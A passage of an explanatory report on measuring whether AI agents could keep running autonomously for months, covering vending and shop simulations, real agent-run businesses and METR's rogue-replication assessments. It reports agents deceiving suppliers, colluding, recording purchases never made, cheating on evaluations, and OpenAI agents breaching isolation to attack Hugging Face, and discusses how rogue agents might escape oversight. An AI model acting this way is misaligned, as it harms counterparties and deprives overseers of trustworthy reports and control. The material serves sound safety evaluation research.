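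Backlund and Petersson also varied the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. At $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. With no fee, the agent didn't sell more than it did at $2 a day, because it tended to skip from one day to the next without doing anything. Having bills to pay might therefore keep a rogue agent working as well as threaten it, although results from one small model are weak evidence.

### Was the context window to blame?

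Backlund and Petersson concluded that a growing context couldn't be the whole explanation for the agents' breakdowns. Across nine models, the average day on which a model's context window filled had a correlation of only 0.167 with the average day on which its sales stopped. A better memory system alone might therefore not solve the problem.

That figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which took 111 days to fill its window but stopped selling after 25. Across the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even a correlation that high wouldn't show that full windows caused the failures. An agent that sends many messages per simulated day would fill its window and reach the 2,000-message limit sooner, whether or not one caused the other.

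Other results support the paper's conclusion better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. GPT-4o mini did worse with a limit of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, so a larger limit evidently didn't help these agents work out whether a delivery had arrived.

### A full year and better models

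Andon Labs replaced the test in late 2025. According to Epoch AI, the second version covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end. TechFeed reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 million to 100 million tokens. The first version took about 25 million tokens.

The table lists the main results in rough order of release. The first two come from Futurism's report of the leaderboard in February 2026, and the others from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

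| Model | Average balance after a simulated year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Every run starts with $500, so the best model's profit roughly tripled in less than a year. The increase came from newly released models. No agent carried its experience from one run to the next, so the leaderboard can't show how much an agent would gain from running the same business for a second year.

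Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Claude Opus 5, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as a step back from its predecessor. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The leaderboard averages five runs per model, and the September comparison averages six. The stated margins are $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra and $2,094 for Claude Opus 5. If these are standard errors, even the gap of more than $4,300 between the two models is less than twice its standard error.

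People often compare these scores with a human figure of $63,000, which Epoch AI describes as Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could make. Nobody earned that amount in the simulation. GPT-6 Astra's score is about a quarter of the estimate, which is a useful indication of how much room for improvement remains. The estimate doesn't show how a typical person would do, or how often a person would go bankrupt.

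The balances may also overstate what an agent could keep earning. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Real suppliers might demand their money back or refuse further orders, and some would probably tell other suppliers.

### What competition did to income

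Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, the Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Arena scores are not comparable with the ones in the table. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) confuses the two, giving Claude Opus 5's single-player score of $11,182 as its Arena score. In the July Arena round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Claude Opus 5 second with about $7,000, the reverse of their single-player order.

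| Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All five models earned less when they had competitors, although the September round had only four games. In that round, the three competing agents together ended with about $26,600, compared with the $34,200 they would have had if each had kept its single-player income. Three machines still earned much more than one, but a fourth and a fifth would presumably have added less and less. A rogue agent's copies would face the same problem if they all sold the same thing.

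### An online shop for 365 days

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a different simulation for which measured human results are available, had agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days. The agent chooses from 98,843 real products, sets prices, and buys each item from a supplier only when a customer orders it. It pays the supplier immediately but gets the customer's money later, so a rush of orders can leave it short of cash. Refunds and bad reviews also arrive late, when the agent may have forgotten why it chose the product.

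Each agent started with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan. Fines that it couldn't pay came out of the deposit, and the shop closed permanently if the deposit ran out. The agent could act twice a day, or 730 times over the year.

Shi and colleagues ran eight models three times in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 48 runs. The ReAct scaffold is a simple loop with little more than the shop's own tools. Hermes adds memory, planning, code execution and the ability to save procedures as skills. The table gives average final assets in thousands of yuan.

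| Model | ReAct | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 59.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.7 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.7 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.6 | 16.7 |

Three people with no experience of online selling averaged 217,600 yuan. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, reached 27.3% of that. The gap is very large, though the people may have had some advantages in how they saw the shop, because they used a dashboard designed for human players and spread the simulated year over five real days. The standard deviation across Qwen3.7-Max's three runs in Hermes was 55% of their average, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct.

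A simple program with no language model earned 24,500 yuan. Every day it removed products that had supplier problems or had gone a week without a sale, and replaced them with products matching keywords from the day's market report. It beat 6 of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold. A rogue agent could write a similar program and use its model only for problems the program couldn't handle, so an agent with a poor record of sustained attention might still run a steady business.

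On average, even the weakest of the 16 combinations roughly doubled its starting 3,000 yuan. If an agent only had to stay in business, that profit would matter more than finishing far behind the people. The shop would look much less successful if the agent also had to pay for its own computing.

### Agents that did less and less

The people in MerchantBench stayed active throughout the year. For each run, Shi and colleagues identified the 30-day period with the most decision windows in which the player did nothing in the shop. Even in these periods, the people acted in every window. Claude Opus 4.8 acted in 45% of windows in its least active period with ReAct, and Kimi K2.6 in 11%.

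Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct took some action in 68% of windows in the first quarter and 23% in the last. As it did less, it spent a larger share of its effort checking for supplier problems and a smaller share finding new products. It still responded to events but had largely stopped trying to improve the shop. Backlund and Petersson also found that agents used their tools less as the simulation went on, most noticeably after about 120 days.

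Some agents stopped for a reason they had made up. On day 104, one Kimi K2.6 agent decided that its shop couldn't recover, though it still had useful actions available. It did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. A Qwen3.7-Max agent misremembered the end of the test as day 285 and stopped filling empty places in its shop on day 282, with 83 days left. It noticed the mistake only when the simulation continued past day 285.

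A Claude Opus 4.8 agent wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, when each product had its own demand. It cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Nothing in the shop broke, and sales from the remaining products would have looked normal. Persistent notes can keep a silent error like this from being corrected. A test of 50 simulated days would have ended before the cuts began.

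Staying active was not enough to do well. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct acted in at least 99% of windows throughout the year and made 7,257 tool calls, almost as many as the human participants' average of 8,311, but it earned less than a fifth as much as they did. The humans got better at choosing products that customers wanted in each season and bought more expensive stock once they had the money, while several agents kept choosing products at about the same prices all year.

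Hermes raised average final assets by 53% across the eight models. In 17 of its 24 runs, it saved at least one skill drawn from the agent's experience. GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one in every run, and its skills described how to collect evidence, handle risks and check each change. But Kimi K2.6 also saved at least one in every run and did slightly worse in Hermes than in ReAct, while Claude Opus 4.8 saved none and did slightly better. To find out how much the skills contributed, the researchers would have to run Hermes with the skills turned off.

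### A year that takes a few hours

A simulated year takes little real time to run. Runs of the first Vending-Bench covered up to 222 simulated days in 5 to 10 real hours. In the second version, agents sent 3,000 to 6,000 messages over 365 simulated days, or about 8 to 16 a day. An agent running continuously in the real world could send that many within a few hours.

A simulated year preserves some of what makes a real year hard. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), an agent runs up to four online shops, and each tool takes simulated minutes to use. The record of a year's work overflows the context window many times, and the scaffold removes the oldest parts, so the agent has to rely on its notes. Bad decisions also have time to do damage, because cash and stock carry over from day to day.

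But researchers have to build every change into a simulation themselves. MerchantBench takes its demand from real sales between June 2025 and May 2026, so its customers' tastes shift as they did in that year. Its supplier problems (price rises, missing products and slow deliveries) each last one to four weeks, and then the supplier returns to normal. Shi and colleagues built in this recovery so that the simulated world wouldn't drift over the year. Wijk's examples of ordinary change, such as a website that closes, are mostly permanent. An agent that waits for problems to pass would therefore do better in the simulation than in real use.

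The agent's tools also keep the same names and formats all year, its model and scaffold keep working, and no one tries to find the agent or shut it down.

Finally, the agent doesn't pay for the computers that run it. GPT-6 Astra's average profit in Vending-Bench 2 is $41 a day, which would rent one H100 for about 14 to 16 hours at the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assumed. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 H100s to run at its usual precision, so the money would cover little more than half an hour a day. That might be enough for a dozen decisions about a vending machine, but not for an agent that worked all day on new plans. One vending machine may be too small a business to support such an agent.

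The final balance is also a poor guide to why an agent did well or badly. *AutoVend* (2026), which extends the idea to several vending sites, therefore tracks the agent's work at each site and how its performance changes over time as well. The most useful information for judging persistence would be when an agent first went wrong and whether it was recovering when the year ended.

### A real shop in an office

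In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent was instructed to make a profit from popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, called Claudius, could keep notes, search the web, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, according to Willison's *Project Vend*.

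The agent running the office shop lost money. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that staff talked it into steep discounts and that at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The staff looked for weaknesses, though they weren't trying to shut the shop down. They could also argue with the agent, whereas customers in the simulation only buy or don't buy according to a formula.

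By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) explains that the agents made all the business decisions. People did the physical work, and Andon Labs staff might help with ordering or restocking for a fee if an agent asked. A rogue agent could also pay people to do such work, but it would have to find them and give them a reason to trust it.

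The shop did better in a second phase, after Anthropic and Andon Labs had introduced a newer model, new instructions and tools, and a second agent called Seymour Cash with a separate role. IntuitionLabs, a secondary source, reports that discounts fell after Seymour Cash arrived. Because the operators changed so much at once, we can't tell which change helped most. The agent may also have learned something from its first months, but the improvement isn't evidence that it did, because people had studied the failures and redesigned the system.

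A better set-up, such as adding a supervising agent, did not always prevent failure. In a newspaper's office, one agent ran a vending kiosk with $1,000 while a second acted as its chief executive. According to Futurism, the agents ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was soon ruined.

Fortune (2026) reports that when Vendo, a later agent from Andon Labs, received dozens of requests at once before a conference, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had never made. It ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson told Fortune that the agent is very good at a single task but struggles with a hundred at once.

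Those false records are a real-world version of the bad notes in the memory experiments. The conference date limited how long the error could stay hidden. A false record about a routine bill or a backup might have gone unnoticed until the agent needed to rely on it.

### A shop with a three-year lease

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. According to Observer, the company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna, which uses Anthropic's Claude, manages the shop and its two human employees.

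How long the shop stays open will be weak evidence of how well Luna runs it. The $100,000 would pay more than 13 months' rent with no sales, though wages and stock would use it up sooner. The founders also want to find out where the agent fails, not to maximise profit, and they say they monitor every interaction. If they correct a serious mistake in time, the shop will survive a failure that could have closed it had Luna been working alone.

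Luna also has help that no simulation provides, because employees who see an empty shelf or an odd order can mention it without being asked. Their help could make the shop much more reliable than the agent would be alone, but it also makes it hard to tell how many of the shop's good decisions were Luna's.

The company has also opened a café in Sweden. In an interview with the founders, Latent Space lists rotten tomatoes among the hidden difficulties of running a physical business. Fresh food spoils within days if an agent forgets about it, while crisps can keep for a month, so lapses of attention lead to losses sooner in a café than in a vending machine.

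Reliable results for the café are hard to find. Distill Intelligence, an automated news summary, reports that the agent, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, but it gives no period or costs, so the figures don't show whether the café is profitable or close to failure. The summary also mentions that Mona lost money on one event for publicity, so a loss can be deliberate.

When these businesses improved, people had usually changed the model or repaired the system around it. None of the businesses has yet shown how much of the improvement came from the agent's own learning. Andon Labs could test this by running a shop's current agent in simulation twice, once with its months of notes and once without them. Until somebody does that, real operation is better evidence of the problems agents meet than of how fast they learn to deal with them.

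### Agents in a developer's own systems

The agents in these businesses all had permission to run, as did the ones that developers use for their own work. How long such agents run depends as much on the company as on the agent. OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-horizon models, which can work on one job for long stretches, describes how the company stopped the models by pausing an internal deployment, regardless of how long they could have kept working.

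That same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had shared more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack.

Evaluators usually treat separate runs as independent, but the agents in this incident exchanged nearly 60 messages and files each on average. Anything one agent discovered could reach hundreds of others. They might succeed sooner than the formula for independent attempts predicts, or they might all repeat one agent's mistake.

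The attack didn't test whether the agents could keep running for months. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the agents were part of an evaluation, so they didn't have to earn money to keep running. They never faced a month of bills, changing prices or faulty software. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. A group of agents can therefore do serious harm before anyone knows whose they are, even if it couldn't keep running for a month.

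## What can a short test rule out, and how could it show more?

Tests that use long simulations or real businesses are still rare, so most claims about what agents could do over months are based on tests that last hours. These short tests are better at showing what an agent can do than what it can't. If an agent copies itself to a new machine in a test, it can do so, at least in those conditions. If it fails, we learn only that this agent, set up in this way, did not succeed within this budget. It might have succeeded with another week, better notes or a program that restarted it whenever it gave up.

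Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat every test result as a property of a whole system, which they write as

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model, H is the harness, or scaffold, E is the environment, and U is the person or institution that gives the agent its job and permissions. Changing any of these can change the result. A rogue agent would probably have a different scaffold and environment from those in the test, and nobody would have given it permission to run.

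Zhu and Cai note that a single completed run can show that something is feasible but provides little evidence about rare failures. If an agent succeeds once in METR's usual six runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 64%. If it fails all six, the rate could still be as high as 39%.

### When failing an easy step rules out the whole

A failure is much more informative if the test covers something that any surviving agent would have to be able to do. The argument goes like this:

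1. To survive for months, an agent must be able to do X.
2. X is easier than surviving for months.
3. The agent can't do X.
4. Therefore, it can't survive for months.

Kinniment and colleagues argued this way in 2023, and UK AISI interprets RepliBench similarly. The logic is sound, but a short test supports the third step only for an agent with a few hours and an empty memory. An agent that fails X in the test might still manage it later if:

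- it fails most attempts by chance, can tell when one has worked, and loses little by failing;
- it keeps what it learns from each failure and uses it in the next attempt;
- it finds a way around X, such as paying a person to install software that it can't install itself;
- it acquires a better scaffold or model.

Running for more months doesn't help an agent with a step that has a deadline. An agent that has to move its files before a hosting company deletes them might have three days, however long it has already been running. Extra time also doesn't help if the agent fails for the same reason every time and never finds out why.

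The argument worked well for the agents of 2023. They could complete only the easiest tasks on a list that the researchers thought was easier than ARA, so they would have needed to overcome or avoid many separate obstacles. The argument works less well for newer agents, because they pass many of the component tests. Once an agent can do X, the argument provides no evidence about its chance of survival.

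### A 20-hour safety margin

In November 2025, METR made a version of this argument with an explicit margin. It assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or a model OpenAI might develop in the next six months, could acquire and keep the resources to operate independently of humans.

METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It projected that the horizon could reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 in the worst case, using a pessimistic estimate of the trend and allowing that OpenAI might have had similar models before the release. METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours would be too low for rogue replication. An agent would have to carry out much more complex operations reliably while fraud teams and law enforcement tried to stop it, and agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on METR's tasks.

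The 20-hour figure is about seven times the measured horizon and 1.5 times the worst case. METR claimed only that a horizon shorter than 20 hours isn't enough for an agent to survive, not that agents become able to survive at 20 hours. This claim is a judgement about how task difficulty relates to survival, which no experiment has measured.

METR said that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could make the projection wrong. It also relied on statements from OpenAI that it hadn't verified, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities. METR had introduced a checklist for such statements in its evaluation of GPT-5 (METR, 2025), and warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

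By June 2026, the measurement had become unreliable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. The model's estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
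| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as success raised the estimate by a factor of at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with only 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and even under the strictest treatment the interval extended to twice the 20-hour level. The time-horizon test could therefore no longer show that a model was safely below that level.

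METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR also noted that if future models misbehave less often, testing them before release can't establish whether training removed the bad tendencies or taught the models to avoid getting caught. Telling these apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

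### What a hundred clean runs show

Suppose evaluators run an agent 100 times for 8 hours and never see a terminal failure. If the hazard rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of such a clean record is

e^(−800λ)

If an agent has a constant hazard rate of λ terminal failures per hour, the chance of no failures in a hundred runs totalling 800 hours is e^(−800λ). This falls to 5% when 800λ is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the hazard rate is about 3 failures per 800 hours, or about 8 per 90 days (2,160 hours). At that rate, an agent would have a 0.03% chance of lasting the full 90 days. A hundred clean runs are also compatible with a rate of zero, at which the agent would certainly last, and they provide almost no evidence about which rate is closer to the truth.

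| Clean 8-hour runs | Upper bound on the rate, per 90 days | Chance of lasting 90 days at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.081 | 92% |

Evaluators would need about 15,800 clean runs, or 14 years of running time, to show with the same confidence that an agent has at least a 95% chance of lasting 90 days. They could complete these runs within days by testing thousands of agents in parallel.

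The same calculation applies to harmful behaviour. An agent that never tries to leave its test environment in 800 hours might still try about eight times in 90 days.

All these figures hold only if hour 1,000 resembles hour 5. Suppose an agent's log files fill 0.15% of its disk every hour. After an 8-hour run, the logs would take up 1.2% of the disk, and none of a million such runs would fail. In a continuous run, the disk would fill up on day 28.

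Assuming a constant hazard rate can also make an agent look too fragile. Suppose 10 of the 100 runs end in terminal failure. Under that assumption, the agent would have practically no chance of lasting 90 days. But if all 10 failures happened during a one-time installation, and nothing later is dangerous, its chance would be about 90%.

An agent running Andon Labs' café in Stockholm made a similar mistake about missing data. According to a talk by one of the company's founders, the agent concluded that the opening hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time.

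### Forecasting behaviour that hasn't happened yet

Developers face a related problem with models that answer billions of queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once many people use a model. Several groups have tried to estimate the chance of such events from small samples.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, started from the fact that a model can give a different response each time it receives the same query. A query that produced a harmless answer may therefore still have a small chance p of producing a harmful one. As developers try more queries, they tend to find some with a higher p. Jones and colleagues found that the highest value expected among n queries roughly follows

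−log p = C × n^(−c)

where C and c are constants that they estimated from the ten riskiest queries in a small test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. With logarithms to base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it by a third each time, to about 1.8. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then have about a 1.7% chance, although no query in the small test came close to that.

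The forecasts were fairly accurate. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%, and forecasts of the highest risk were too low about a third of the time. A factor of ten is a large error for an agent that may need to run for months, but a forecast with that error is much better than assuming that an unseen event can't happen.

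Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. On questions where no prompt in the small sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, forecasts of the highest probability any prompt would give the bad answer were off by 0.14 on average. They caution that answers to these questions may not reflect what a model would do in a more open-ended situation.

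Later methods make rare behaviour more common, then correct their estimates to account for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples responses from an unsafe version of a model and weights each harmful one by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's probability. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the same general approach, and warns that rare events can dominate safety concerns as agents act for longer without human oversight. To use these methods, evaluators need enough access to the model to build the unsafe version.

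*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's responses. A program repeatedly keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme behaviour and searches near them for prompts that produce even more extreme behaviour. If each of three stages keeps a tenth of the prompts and 40% of the final group cross the danger line, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or one in 2,500. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the researchers tested only for excessively long and repetitive responses, and they don't interpret the results as rates in real use.

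These methods are better suited to forecasting what many agents would do on their first day than what one agent would do after a thousand hours. Jones and colleagues extrapolated from a few queries to many more of the same kind, and they didn't study what happens when the kind of query changes. By day 90, an agent's prompt may contain notes and problems that no first-day prompt contained.

### Larger budgets and better preparation

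Evaluators can plot an agent's success against its budget to see whether it was still improving when the test ended. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget at the time, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Once the long runs exist, this takes relatively little extra work, because evaluators can calculate the result for a smaller budget by counting every run that didn't finish within it as a failure.

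A flat curve can mislead if agents stop early. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), a study of agents that build models of biological tissue, GPT-6.1 Sol had four hours per run but took a median of 70 minutes and reached the time limit in 4 of 225 runs. Most of the agents would probably have gained nothing from an eight-hour limit, but some might have improved their work if something had made them continue. A rogue agent's scaffold could restart the model whenever it stopped, so a test should include a scaffold that does the same.

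Testing several scaffolds shows how much a result depends on the set-up. When METR tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated horizon fell below an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold. The task sets weren't identical, but an evaluator who had used only Codex would probably have greatly underestimated the model. Testing several scaffolds mostly requires skilled work, because evaluators have to adapt a scaffold to each new model. They also can't know how much better a model would perform with a scaffold that nobody has built. METR partly relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

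Evaluators could also fine-tune the model, training it further on practice tasks before the test. If it still failed, that would be stronger evidence of a real limit, because the agent would already have had much of the benefit of practice, though better training might still succeed. If it passed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the evaluators might have taught it something it would never have learned alone. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights or the developer's help.

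### Starting from months of real history

A test could start with the memory of an agent that has already been running for months. Andon Labs has built a simulation that copies a real business's environment, including the agent's accumulated history, and continues from that point. Evaluators can then repeat the same situation many times, which they can't do in the real business.

The company tried this after Gemini, running one of its radio stations, agreed to play a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. It made copies of the station and gave four models the same request 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in more than half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. The single incident at the real station couldn't have shown how often any of the models would play the song. But even a model that refused all 25 times could still have an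 11% chance of playing it on each request.

The same method could test persistence. Evaluators could copy an agent's state in its third month, cause the same outage in 25 copies and count how many recover. They could then repeat the test with the agent's notes removed to measure how much its experience helped. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which studies agents doing AI research, cautions that such estimates depend on how the agent stores its experience and when the researchers erase it.

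This approach requires somebody to run an agent for months first, and the agent's history comes from a business that its operators wanted to keep going. The simulation also becomes less like the real business the longer it runs. Petersson reported that agents showed far fewer signs of knowing they were in a simulation, but that this reduction was mainly in the first few turns.

### Replaying real conversations

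OpenAI tests new models on conversations people had with older ones. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, removed the older model's last response from each, and had the new model write a replacement. They measured how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour appeared, and could check their predictions against real use after release.

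In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used simulated deployments to predict how often a model would show particular behaviours after release. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 comparable cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst prediction was 21 times too low, for "calculator hacking", in which the model used a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

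OpenAI also applied the method to 120,000 records of coding agents used by its staff. Letting the new model act on live systems would have been dangerous, so another model simulated the results of its actions. The simulated runs became almost indistinguishable from real ones when the simulating model had access to the original records and files.

Replay gives evaluators realistic situations they don't have to invent, but the company needs the records and permission to use them. Outside researchers can use public conversations instead, but the average error with those was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

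The method also misses behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. An agent that wrote 1,000 messages a day would have a 36% chance of showing behaviour that occurs at that rate within 90 days. Because the researchers replaced only one response in each conversation, they couldn't see how one bad decision would affect an agent over the next month. The record of a helpful coding agent may also be very unlike the situation of an agent trying to support itself.

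### Causing faults during the run

*Beyond Final Scores* points out that a run without setbacks can't show whether an agent would recover from them. Researchers can build setbacks into a test by changing the environment during the run, as with Asawa and colleagues' altered database and MerchantBench's supplier problems.

Evaluators can learn far more by causing faults than by waiting for them. Suppose an agent meets a serious fault once a fortnight on average. A hundred 8-hour runs would include only two or three natural faults, but evaluators could cause one in every run. If the agent recovered every time, they could be 95% confident that its chance of failing to recover from such a fault was at most about 3%. Its chance of getting through the 6.4 or so faults expected in 90 days would then be at least 82%. A hundred clean runs without planned faults couldn't rule out a 90-day survival chance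 as low as 0.03%.

This works only if the planned faults resemble those the agent would meet and evaluators assume roughly the right frequency. Evaluators can plan for a closed website or a price rise, but not for a problem that nobody has thought of. They would also need to include silent faults, which agents often miss. A fault in the first few hours may be easier to repair than one in a system that the agent built two months ago and has changed many times since. Causing faults in copies of a long-running agent would address this last problem.

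### A few very long runs

A continuous run of several months is the most direct way to observe failures that take months to develop. Even three 90-day runs without a terminal failure would be compatible with a 63% chance of failing within 90 days. But that figure doesn't depend on late hours resembling early ones, because the runs include both.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), one agent considered six approaches to its research problem and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left before its original deadline but never changed its approach again. Another agent declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected its paper. Both spent less than half their budget for using the model. A shorter test might have shown that the first agent ran out of ideas, but not how long it would continue without finding new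 ones.

Cost limits how often evaluators can run long tests. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) ran agents 1,300 times on 20 software tasks that take them several hours. No combination of model and scaffold completed more than 30% of tasks on the first attempt. Agents often failed because they checked their work badly, recovered poorly from errors or stopped too soon. The researchers recommend using the benchmark only occasionally because it is so expensive, and a run of several months would cost far more.

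The results would also be slow. If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, the leading models' horizon would grow by about 60% during a 90-day test. By the time evaluators learned how an agent failed over three months, developers might already have a more capable one.

### Repeating the assessment on a schedule

Repeated assessments can keep up with changes in models, scaffolds and the ways companies use them. METR considers periodically assessing a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual practice of assessing one model when it is publicly released. Some of the most capable agents work inside companies before public release, and a company can improve their tools or give them more access at any time.

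The first exercise of this kind covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, according to METR. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second one from August to October. The gap between them was more than four months, long enough for the time horizon to double at the recent rate. More frequent assessments would shorten it, but each one takes staff time and requires companies to share private information.

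Monitoring between assessments could help too. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest observed chance of unwanted behaviour while people use a model, and updating the forecast with new evidence. This would let developers notice gradual changes that a test before release couldn't have included. It would work only while the developer could observe the agent, so it couldn't show how a rogue agent changed after leaving the company's systems.
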